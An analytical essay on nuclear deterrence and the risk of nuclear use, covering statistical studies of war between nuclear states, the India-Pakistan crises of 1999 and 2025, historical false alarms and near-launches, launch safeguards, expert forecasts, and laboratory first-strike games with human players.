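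The great powers might have stayed at peace even without nuclear weapons. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) presents a model in which nuclear weapons alone do not produce stable alliances. Trade, or something like it, is needed to explain why so many countries without the bomb also live in relative peace. The long gap since 1945 may also be due to chance. If wars on the scale of the two world wars came at random, on average once every fifty years, about a fifth of the gaps between them would last 81 years or more.

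Statisticians disagree about whether war has declined. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds that the chance of a large war seems to have stayed constant. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), which covers wars from 1816 to 2007, finds some evidence of a decline from 1947 onwards. Such a decline could be due to nuclear weapons, but it could also be due to the Marshall Plan, the founding of NATO or the division of Europe between two superpowers, which all date from the same few years.

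The most important question for the "pulled pin" argument is why rivals have not used nuclear weapons against each other, and deterrence is the strongest explanation. Trade does not explain why Washington and Moscow stepped back from their crises, because they traded little during the Cold War. The taboo against using nuclear weapons does more to protect countries without the bomb. It may also have helped rivals indirectly, by keeping wars in places like Korea from becoming nuclear and drawing in the other superpower.

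### Do nuclear pairs fight less?

Several political scientists have used data on war to estimate the effect of nuclear weapons. They usually record whether each pair of states fought in each year, then estimate how the odds change when one or both have the bomb. Rauchhaus (2009) used this method in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* and found that war becomes far less likely when both states are nuclear and more likely when only one is. He also found more small conflicts between nuclear states, which supports the stability-instability paradox.

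He estimated that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2015) re-examined the result in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* and found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. They also found no significant difference in low-level fighting.

In an earlier article about the work, Bell and Miller (2013) blamed a computational error for inflating the effect by a factor of several million. Numbers of that size usually appear when one group in the data has almost no events. If nuclear pairs had no wars, the standard model would keep fitting better as their estimated odds of war fell towards zero, and the software would stop at some arbitrary tiny number.

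Bell and Miller also took more account of how the pairs of states differed before they had nuclear weapons. Many pairs already had good reasons for peace, because most nuclear states are not neighbours and a conventional war between great powers would be ruinous. India and Pakistan, however, were fighting long before they had the bomb. Once Bell and Miller allowed for each pair's earlier conflicts, they no longer found the extra small wars between nuclear states that Rauchhaus had reported.

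A rough calculation shows how little data there is on whether nuclear weapons prevent war. By 2000, pairs of nuclear states had accumulated about 800 years of relations, counting each pair separately and including friendly ones. If similar pairs without the bomb fought one war every 1,000 years, we would expect 0.8 wars among the nuclear pairs, with a 45 percent chance of none. There was arguably one, at Kargil, where the death toll was close to the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Counting Kargil as a war makes nuclear pairs look slightly more prone to war than the others, while leaving it out makes the bomb look completely effective at preventing war.

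The data are too thin to show even a large deterrent effect reliably, so "not significantly less likely" does not mean that the bomb has no effect. A later reanalysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs of states again found a deterrent effect. Lesser conflicts provide more cases to study. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to turn to violent aggression, although the weapons had little effect on how often crises happened. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier results were mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflicts. They found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly.

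That pattern fits deterrence. It is also a reason not to assume that nuclear states at peace had no quarrel, since many were still trying to hurt each other indirectly.

### India and Pakistan, 1999 and 2025

Direct fighting between nuclear states is a harder test. The Soviet Union and China clashed on their border in 1969, but India and Pakistan are the main example. In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers, some posing as militants, occupied mountain posts near Kargil on India's side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India fought to retake the posts with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but ordered its pilots not to cross the line, although this made their attacks harder and more dangerous.

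In 1965, before either country had the bomb, India responded to a Pakistani incursion in Kashmir by invading Pakistan across the international border. The contrast with 1999 supports Gerchicoff's view that nuclear weapons made both countries cautious then, though India also had other reasons for restraint. It was winning, it wanted to keep foreign sympathy, and American pressure helped persuade Pakistan to withdraw in July.

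India was less restrained in May 2025. A paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts that crisis as the sixth militarised one since the 1998 tests. Gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck what it called terrorist sites across the border. Both sides then used missiles, drones and artillery. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, a think-tank report, describes the confrontation as their most severe since the war of 1971. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) finds that the fighting crossed earlier thresholds in its geographic reach, the weapons used and the damage done. The fighting stopped on 10 May after American diplomacy.

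Indian cruise missiles hit Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Use-or-lose pressure should be at its worst in such a situation, but Pakistan held back its Babur cruise missile, which can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Faisal, Khan and Saadia (2026), in *Pakistan's New Logic of Limited War May Not Keep War Limited*, say it did so because a launch might have looked like a step towards nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) similarly says that India might have mistaken a conventional strike with any Pakistani missile for the start of a nuclear one.

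Nobody outside the two governments knows how close they came. The Bulletin article repeats reports that Pakistan had convened, or was about to convene, the National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons. Akhtar (2026) says in *Stability under Pressure* that no such meeting took place and that the reports were early rumours. Even a confirmed meeting would not show how close the two governments came, because it could have been a signal to Washington as much as a preparation for war.

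BASIC attributes the end of such crises to what it calls "mutual confidence". Because both sides fear nuclear war, each trusts the other not to force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation. If that is right, premise 4 is too strong. India and Pakistan cannot bind themselves to restraint, but after six crises each has some idea of where the other will stop.

Governments may also learn from each crisis that ends safely that they have more room to act than they thought. In 1999 India would not send aircraft over the Line of Control, but in 2025 it bombed air bases well inside Pakistan. Akhtar calls it dangerous for India to assume that it can keep using force across the border while Pakistan holds back. The yearly risk between two rivals can therefore rise with experience as well as fall, which supports the weak conclusion.

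### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so retaliation in kind was never the main restraint on Russia. Russia invaded in February 2022 and has made nuclear threats since. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that American intelligence that autumn saw a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled the Russian troops in Kherson. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), this assessment apparently led Washington to start a diplomatic campaign warning Moscow of the consequences.

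The Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro river in November without being encircled. The 50 percent forecast applied only if they were encircled, so non-use is no evidence of whether it was too high.

Later events are more informative. Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers that Russia can use to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia still did not use a nuclear weapon. A strike on scattered Ukrainian troops would have gained little, the United States had threatened a severe response, and China, which Russia needed, had publicly opposed nuclear use. The weapon's limited usefulness, deterrence and the taboo all favored restraint, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered most.

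The threats had some effect on American policy, though no weapon was used. Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state until January 2025, acknowledged that fear of nuclear use was one reason Washington was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons. He said that even a rise in the chance "from 5 to 15 per cent" would be extremely serious. Such threats are examples of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". But a threat loses force each time nothing follows it, which may tempt whoever made it to do something riskier.

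### How much can 77 years prove?

Even a constant 2 percent yearly risk of use would leave a 21 percent chance of no use in the 77 years since 1949. The highest constant risk that would leave at least a 5 percent chance of that outcome, a threshold statisticians often use, is about 3.8 percent a year. Higher constant risks are hard to believe, but all lower ones remain possible, including some that would make use almost certain within two centuries.

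The record provides especially little evidence for choosing between the levels of risk people argue about. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent gives a 93 percent chance of 77 years without use, only twice the chance at a yearly risk of 1 percent. Someone who first thought the two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by two to one. Yet the higher risk makes use over the next century more than six times as likely. The world would need about 300 years without use to bring the upper bound down to 1 percent a year.

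Even 3.8 percent may be too low a bound, because it is calculated as if every year were an equal test. Most years have no crisis in which anyone would use a nuclear weapon. If the danger is concentrated in crises, we should count crises instead of years, and there are far fewer of them. India and Pakistan have come through six since 1998 without using a nuclear weapon. By the same standard, that record rules out only a risk above 39 percent per crisis.

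### Would anyone be here to see the worst outcome?

Survival since 1945 may also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A nuclear war that killed everyone would have left no observers, so anyone looking back will find a past without such a war, however dangerous that past was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes this argument about extinction risks, mainly natural ones such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions.

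In their example, a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening in some long period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Imagine 100 such worlds. Fifty have no catastrophe, and five of the other fifty survive theirs. Humanity still exists in 55 worlds, and only five of those, or one in eleven, have a catastrophe in their past. People in those worlds who took one in eleven as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

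Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out half of the evidence. Survival is itself a reason to think the risk is low, because dangerous worlds rarely last. In the example, a world has a 55 percent chance of surviving one period, but only about one chance in 160,000 of surviving twenty. Survivors with a long history are therefore much more likely to be living in a safer world. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the risk.

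He compares two ways of studying a diet. A researcher who seeks out people aged 100 and finds that none has died of a heart attack learns nothing about whether their diet is healthy. If the researcher instead picks young people at random and they all reach 100, their diet looks very good. Humanity since 1949 is more like the second group, because nobody chose our world for study on the basis that it had survived.

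*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers whether surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. Suppose the war had a 10 percent chance of causing extinction in one kind of world and a 90 percent chance in another, and that both kinds seemed equally likely beforehand. Someone living afterwards should then consider the safer kind nine times as likely as the other. The post argues that this conclusion holds even if we reason as though we were picked at random from everyone who ever lives, an assumption that might seem to support anthropic shadow.

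Thomas's argument seems right, and even without it, survivorship bias would be a limited problem for nuclear weapons, because most possible uses would leave plenty of witnesses. We would know if India had dropped a nuclear bomb on Lahore, or if Russia had used a small nuclear weapon in Ukraine, so survivorship cannot explain why we see no such cases. If large nuclear wars tend to start with small ones, the lack of small ones is also evidence about how likely large ones are.

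### What forecasters think

Because the record settles so little, we can also ask people who study the subject. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 110 nuclear experts, 41 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The table compares their median answers with those from earlier surveys that the study lists.

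| Survey | Event | Median forecast | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, experts | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005, security experts | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022, experts | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 2022, superforecasters | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024, public | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 10% | 0.5% |
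| 2024, experts | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2024, superforecasters | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

The surveys cover different events, so the rows are not directly comparable. A single bomb on an army base would count in the 1997 survey but not in the 2024 one. No attack occurred in the ten years that the 2005 experts were asked about, but a 20 percent chance of an attack still leaves an 80 percent chance of none. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project on the EA Forum, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 percent. Its forecasters thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely way for one to start.

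In the 2024 study, respondents who gave high estimates of the risk cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of the weapons and the decay of arms control, while those who gave low estimates cited the record since 1945 and mutual deterrence. The median expert thought that a conflict between Russia and the United States with at least 500 deaths would roughly triple the risk. The typical respondent would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, which is surprising because deterrence theory relies heavily on hidden submarines. Either respondents thought other forces would be enough to deter an attack, or they expect a nuclear war to start in some other way.

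Superforecasters have a better general record of accuracy, but most of the evidence for it comes from questions that resolve within six months. The experts know more about the weapons, but they disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 1 percent to 18.5 percent.

Experts disagree even more on narrower questions. For its 2025 study, the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops in which 36 experts and forecasters estimated how likely a crisis that had killed 25 people was to escalate, step by step, to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one scenario involving China, their answers differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, all-out nuclear war would come after about eleven seconds by one participant's figures, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

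Part of the disagreement about how likely an all-out war is comes from multiplying the chances of several steps. If the war requires five steps, lowering the chance of each from 10 percent to 1 percent makes it 100,000 times less likely, so two people who disagree fairly modestly about each step can end up far apart on the result. Members of the group also tended to be confident about how an all-out war would come about, but for every scenario they named at least five different most likely paths.

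The participants agreed more about what would follow a first use. In about two-thirds of cases, their figures implied that a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first regional use, less likely to continue to American use, and least likely to reach an attack on an American state. If they are right, the weak conclusion could come true without the end of civilisation that Russell feared. But many of the participants expected the first use to be a test or a demonstration, and an attack on a city might be much harder to contain.

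## How close has rival control come to accidental or unauthorised use?

A nuclear war that starts with an accident or a false alarm counts towards the weak conclusion even if no leader wants it. Fear of a rival's first strike still contributes to the risk of such a war, because it leads governments to keep weapons ready enough that a mistake could start one.

### How fear turns an error into a war

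A government that cannot hide its weapons from a disarming strike may plan to fire them before the enemy's missiles arrive, a policy called launch on warning. It needs missiles that can launch within minutes, crews on duty day and night, and satellites and radars to detect an attack. Its leaders must decide whether to fire based on sensor data, before anything has exploded, so a false alarm could lead them to launch a first strike that they believe is retaliation.

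A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes far less. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon falsely reported a submarine-launched missile after picking up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, said the call about it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

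Alarms in the US missile warning system were common. Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report to the US Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describes three levels of telephone conference. In the eighteen months to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences at the first level about signals that might have meant an attack on North America. Four signals reached the second level, which brought in senior commanders. No alarm had ever reached the third, which would have brought in the president.

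Four serious alarms in eighteen months means about a 0.7 percent chance of one on any given day. If the chance of a real Soviet attack on a quiet day was one in a million, a serious alarm had only about one chance in 7,000 of being real. But if leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at 1 percent, the same alarm would have a 58 percent chance of being real before anyone checked it. At 5 percent, it would have an 88 percent chance. In the simple model of a first strike, both figures justify launching if *F*/*S* is 0.2, but neither does if it is 0.95. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore also protect against launching on a false alarm, because their owner can wait.

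### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, each carrying nuclear arms. On 27 October, American destroyers hunting one of them, B-59, dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. Washington had told Moscow about the signal, but nobody told the submarine crews, according to *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House. In the report's account, B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire while still under water.

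According to later testimony collected by the National Security Archive (2022), the danger came after B-59 had surfaced that night to recharge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the tower, shining searchlights and firing cannon past the boat. Savitsky thought the war had begun. He ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

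Several safeguards therefore remained. Lewis and colleagues report that firing from B-59 required the agreement of three senior officers, while on the other three boats only the captain and the political officer had to agree. But the stairway was blocked only by chance, and Savitsky had been ready to act without word from Moscow. The evidence is also incomplete, because none of the men who described Savitsky's order was on the tower. Arkhipov was there, but in public he spoke only of what a captain could have done.

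On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane sampling the air near the North Pole for fallout lost its way and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased it, and the United States sent two F-102 fighters to escort it home. Because American forces were on alert, the F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of their usual ones. Each pilot flew alone and could fire by pressing a few buttons, so only his discipline prevented an unauthorised launch. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, did not learn that the U-2 was missing until more than an hour and a half after it had crossed the border. Khrushchev later told Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

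The alert had made American forces harder to surprise but also removed a safeguard. If the F-102s had met the Soviet fighters, a pilot could have used a nuclear weapon without an order.

### False alarms, 1979 to 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed hundreds of Soviet missiles on their way. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. NORAD took eight minutes to rule out an attack, according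 to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

Software that simulated an attack had somehow passed from a test into the live display. Newspapers wrongly reported that a technician had loaded a training tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the air force that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and that the cause could have been human error, computer error or both.

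Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began replacing zeros with twos in the routine messages that NORAD sent to other command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater found that officers soon recognised the mistake, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays showed different attacks at different command posts. At the time, NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending.

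One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. Odom called Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in the middle of the night to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from waking the president when Odom called a third time and said that no other system had detected a launch. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the calls to November 1979, but Lewis and colleagues date them to June 1980. June seems likelier, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and the chip was producing twos, which fits the report of 2,200 missiles.

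Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. That seems right, because the sensors, the final conference and the president were all remaining checks against a launch. Sagan worries that the same chip failure could have coincided with real missile launches. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them looked threatening enough for American commanders to hold a conference. If the chip had failed that morning, the sensors would have shown real missiles alongside the false alarm.

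The best-known Soviet false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles, and the system rated the warning as reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, was supposed to report an attack at once. He thought it odd that anyone would start a war with five missiles, and he could not see their trails, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had probably registered reflected sunlight as rocket exhaust.

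Petrov had to wait another 15 to 20 minutes to be sure, but Soviet leaders would have had only eight to ten minutes to retaliate, so under launch on warning they would have had to decide before they knew whether the warning was real. Nazir and Imtiaz say that retaliation would have been "almost certain" if Petrov had passed on the warning, but they offer no evidence. His superiors, the General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, could each have reached the same conclusion as he did.

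On 25 January 1995, a Norwegian rocket set off a false alarm in a Russian warning system that was working properly. Norwegian scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights, but on Russian radar it closely resembled an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had notified Russia a month earlier, and the message apparently never reached the radar crews. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a launch. He conferred by telephone for several minutes, until the rocket's path showed that it would miss Russia. Unlike any of the American alarms, this one reached a head of state, so fewer safeguards remained. But Yeltsin was on fairly good terms with Washington and had little reason to expect an attack.

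### An exercise and a stray missile

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack for at least two years and thought an exercise might hide one. This exercise included new procedures for releasing the weapons and followed an airlift of 19,000 American troops under radio silence. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their alert level.

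An American intelligence board concluded in 1990 that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983, as The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports. But General Andrian Danilevich, who was serving on the Soviet General Staff, said that nobody there had believed an attack was imminent. The Soviet leadership's records of that week remain secret, so nobody can say how many steps separated the alert from a launch, or whether anyone discussed launching.

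On 9 March 2022 India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. It came down near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. India acknowledged the launch two days later, blamed a technical malfunction, and eventually dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Every safeguard against launching had failed, and the remaining protection was that the missile had no warhead and Pakistan did not respond. The two countries were not in a crisis at the time. In May 2025, when Indian cruise missiles were hitting Pakistani air bases, Pakistan could not have told a stray missile from a deliberate one.

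### Luck or good control?

Lewis and colleagues think the danger of inadvertent use is greater than most people assumed, and that individuals have several times prevented it by ignoring the rules. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan explains that such incidents keep happening because small faults combine in ways no designer foresaw when a system is complicated and its parts affect each other quickly. Organisations then blame a cheap chip or a careless technician and learn too little from the failure.

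Tertrais (2017) reviews the same history in *"On The Brink"—Really?* and argues that no incident since 1945 brought the world close to nuclear war. He attributes this to prudent people and effective controls. On this view, Petrov's response was a human check working as intended rather than a stroke of luck.

We cannot tell from the absence of nuclear war how close rival control has come to accidental or unauthorised use. Lewis and colleagues list thirteen incidents, and only a risk above about 21 percent per incident would be hard to reconcile with avoiding nuclear war in all of them.

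Knowing whether safeguards fail separately or together would help more. If five safeguards each failed independently in one alarm out of ten, all five would fail once in 100,000 alarms. But if a single cause disabled four of them at once in one alarm out of a hundred, all five would fail about once in a thousand alarms. The record contains examples of both. In June 1980 the chip misled several command posts but could not affect the data coming straight from the sensors. The American pursuit of B-59 forced the submarine to the surface and convinced its captain that he was under attack, at a time when he had no contact with Moscow.

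Another test is whether organisations learn from false alarms. Sagan describes how, on 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida while a test tape was running. NORAD was still running tests on live equipment in 1979, and only then built a separate test site. After the chip failed, it changed its message format and told bomber commanders to compare its warnings with the sensors before starting engines. Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not put forces on alert, which supports Tertrais's view.

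Better archives might do the most to settle the disagreement between Tertrais and Sagan. Ten of the thirteen incidents date from 1991 or earlier, which could mean that the danger has fallen, as the forum post *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* argues. But the post also notes that American secrets usually become public after 25 years and that other countries are less open. Bennett, a political scientist, warns that the known cases are a biased sample that can set only a lower bound on the danger. Russian, Chinese or Pakistani files would strengthen Tertrais's case if they revealed many alarms that stopped at the first check, and Sagan's if they revealed a few more in which someone had given an order.

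On the evidence so far, Tertrais is more convincing about peacetime alarms and Sagan about crises. In peacetime, officers had good reason to doubt an alarm and usually had several ways to check it. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an alarm was easier to believe, communications were worse, and both governments had given nuclear weapons to people who could fire them without further orders.

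### Safeguards and what they cost

A nuclear force has to fire when its leader orders it to and never otherwise. Devices that help with one of these requirements often make the other harder to meet.

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. They guard against thieves and rogue officers. A lock on the F-102s' missiles would have stopped the pilots from firing them without the code. But if an attack kills the people who hold the codes, the weapons are useless. American missile submarines went without such locks for most of the Cold War, partly because messages might not get through to them.

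The two-person rule requires two people to act together before a weapon can fire. If each would wrongly turn the key one time in a thousand, both would do so one time in a million, provided they judge independently. They may not, because both are looking at the same screen. The rule also makes retaliation less certain. If each person would refuse a genuine order one time in twenty, a pair would carry it out about 90 percent of the time, and a group of three about 86 percent.

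Hotlines let leaders ask each other what is happening. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, and in 1976 they agreed on emergency messages about nuclear incidents, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. A hotline helps only if people use it and believe what they hear. When Indian military exercises led to a crisis in 1987, India and Pakistan activated theirs only after the American ambassador had arranged a way to end it. Hotlines weaken premise 4 a little, because a government can explain itself in minutes, but it still cannot prove it is telling the truth.

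Some measures make retaliation more certain but also raise the risk of unauthorised use. Governments can give officers advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they lose contact with their leaders. An enemy then gains less by killing the leaders, so the leaders feel less pressure to launch early. But every officer who can act alone on such permission becomes another centre of control. The Soviet submarines in 1962 had orders to use their nuclear torpedoes if depth charges broke the hull or if they came under fire on the surface. B-59's crew could easily have believed that they had come under fire on the surface.

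The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system, which went on duty in 1985, because it feared that American missiles in West Germany could destroy Moscow in about six minutes. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, the system could be used only if Soviet leaders had given permission beforehand, it had lost contact with them, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Three officers in a deep bunker would then decide whether to fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

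Perimeter reduced the pressure to launch on warning. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if Moscow was destroyed could treat a doubtful alarm as Petrov did, and wait. A mistaken radar report could not meet the system's conditions by itself, because it would not produce shaking ground or a burst of light. But once a leader had switched the system on, a single accidental explosion and a broken communications link might have looked like a successful American attack to three officers with no one to ask. Valery Yarynich, one of the designers, thought they might refuse to fire. If so, the system was safer than it looked but also less certain to retaliate.

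The least expensive improvement is to allow more time before responding to a warning. Nazir and Imtiaz describe a proposal to design warning systems so that odd data slows the response, which matters more if artificial intelligence speeds up everything else. Governments can also take missiles off alert. Both measures depend on weapons that would survive an attack during the delay. A country with a small, exposed arsenal takes the greatest risk by slowing down, and it may also have the least money for good sensors.

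### Which incidents needed a rival?

Some of the dangers would have existed even if only one country had nuclear weapons. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, when none of the countries attacking Israel had a nuclear bomb, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked the prime minister, Golda Meir, to allow preparations for a nuclear demonstration. She refused. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow took the briefcase that President Mikhail Gorbachev needed to authorise a launch, and they already held the other two briefcases. In 2007, an American bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without its crew knowing, and 36 hours passed before anyone noticed that the warheads were missing.

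| Incident | Could it have happened with one holder? |
|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Partly, since a hunted captain might fire at any navy |
| U-2 and F-102s, 1962 | Unlikely, since the alert was a response to Soviet missiles |
| American false alarms, 1979 and 1980 | No |
| Petrov, 1983 | No |
| Able Archer, 1983 | No |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | No |
| India's missile, 2022 | Yes, but without the risk of nuclear retaliation |
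| Israel's debate, 1973 | Yes |
| Soviet coup, 1991 | Yes |
| Missing American warheads, 2007 | Yes |

The false alarms all required a rival, because a country with the only nuclear missiles would have no reason to fear a nuclear missile attack or to adopt launch on warning. It could still lose a weapon, suffer a coup or decide to bomb an enemy that could not retaliate in kind. An accidental nuclear explosion would be a disaster with or without a rival, but only a rival could mistake it for the start of a nuclear war and respond with its own weapons.

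## What do people and AI models do in first-strike experiments and crisis games?

Real crises involve greed, old quarrels and faulty equipment as well as fear of a rival, so the effect of fear alone is rarely clear from history. Experimenters can remove the other factors and count how many people still strike.

### Striking when fear is the only motive

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes a game in which two players each received 1,500 yen and a button on a computer screen. They had a limited time, such as a minute, to push the button, and neither knew what the other was doing. If neither pushed, both kept all their money. Whoever pushed first paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. Nobody could make money by pushing the button, yet half of the 32 players pushed it.

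In another condition, only one player in each pair had a working button, so that player had no reason to fear a strike. Only one of these 26 players pushed the button. Spiteful players would have pushed in both conditions, so fear seems to have caused nearly all the strikes.

The fear was also reasonable. When both players push, each has a roughly even chance of being faster, so a player should expect to do better by pushing if the other is more than about 18 percent likely to push. In fact, half of the players pushed. At that rate, a player could expect to lose 500 yen by waiting and only 325 by pushing. Like Schelling's householder and burglar, the players had good reason to push because so many other players were pushing.

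Two later studies used different sums. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes a version with 176 students. For *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (2016), Mifune, Hizen and colleagues recruited 399 students, who played alone or in groups of three. The table covers only games between two individuals.

| Experiment | Loss if struck (yen) | Chance of attack above which striking pays | Share who struck |
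|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, first | 1,000 of 1,500 | 18% | 50% |
| 2013, second | 1,000 of 1,500 | 18% | 30% |
| 2016 | 400 of 500 | 40% | about 40% |
| 2017 | 500 of 1,000 | 33% | 19% |

Striking first cost 100 yen in every experiment. In the 2017 experiment, striking was worthwhile only if the chance that the other player would strike was above 33 percent. Only 19 percent of players struck, so those who did were too fearful. Victims also lost a smaller share of their money in that experiment than in any other. People may respond more to how much they could lose than to the odds of being struck, though four experiments are too few to be sure.

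Of the 34 players who struck in the 2017 study, 17 said afterwards that mutual restraint would satisfy them more than a successful strike. Five preferred a successful strike, and 12 liked both equally.

Governments usually make such decisions in groups. In the experiment by Mifune and colleagues, groups struck other groups about as often as individuals struck individuals, even after five minutes of discussion. When a group faced a single person, it struck about twice as often. The group had more to lose in total, 1,200 yen against 400, and may also have expected a lone opponent to be frightened enough to attack. But more fear does not always lead to more strikes. In a group version of the game in *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023), players under threat felt intense fear but also hope, and their behaviour did not change.

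The button game is over in a minute, so the players have no chance to build trust. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) studied a longer relationship using a first-strike game. Two players earn money over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other at any point. The victim loses everything earned so far, can earn very little afterwards, and can no longer strike. The attacker gains only safety. Players strongly feared that others would strike out of pure nastiness, though the study found no such nastiness, and mutual trust could considerably reduce the hostility. According to *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), fear led up to 80 percent of players to strike.

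### What happens when a strike can backfire?

In all these games the first strike disarms the victim, so premise 3 is true by design. Abbink and colleagues changed this by letting players buy weapons. They paired 228 students at an Australian university for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned about A$2 or A$3 and could spend A$1 on a "rocket". Striking cost A$1.50. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all past earnings and 90 percent of future ones. If both had the same number, a strike ruined both.

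When players could see each other's rockets, one player got ahead in 17 of 29 pairs. The player in front struck in 13 of those pairs, usually at once, and there were no strikes in the other four. In the remaining 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round and neither struck. As deterrence theory predicts, the fear that led players to strike when it was safe did not lead them to strike when the two sides were equal and a strike would have destroyed them too.

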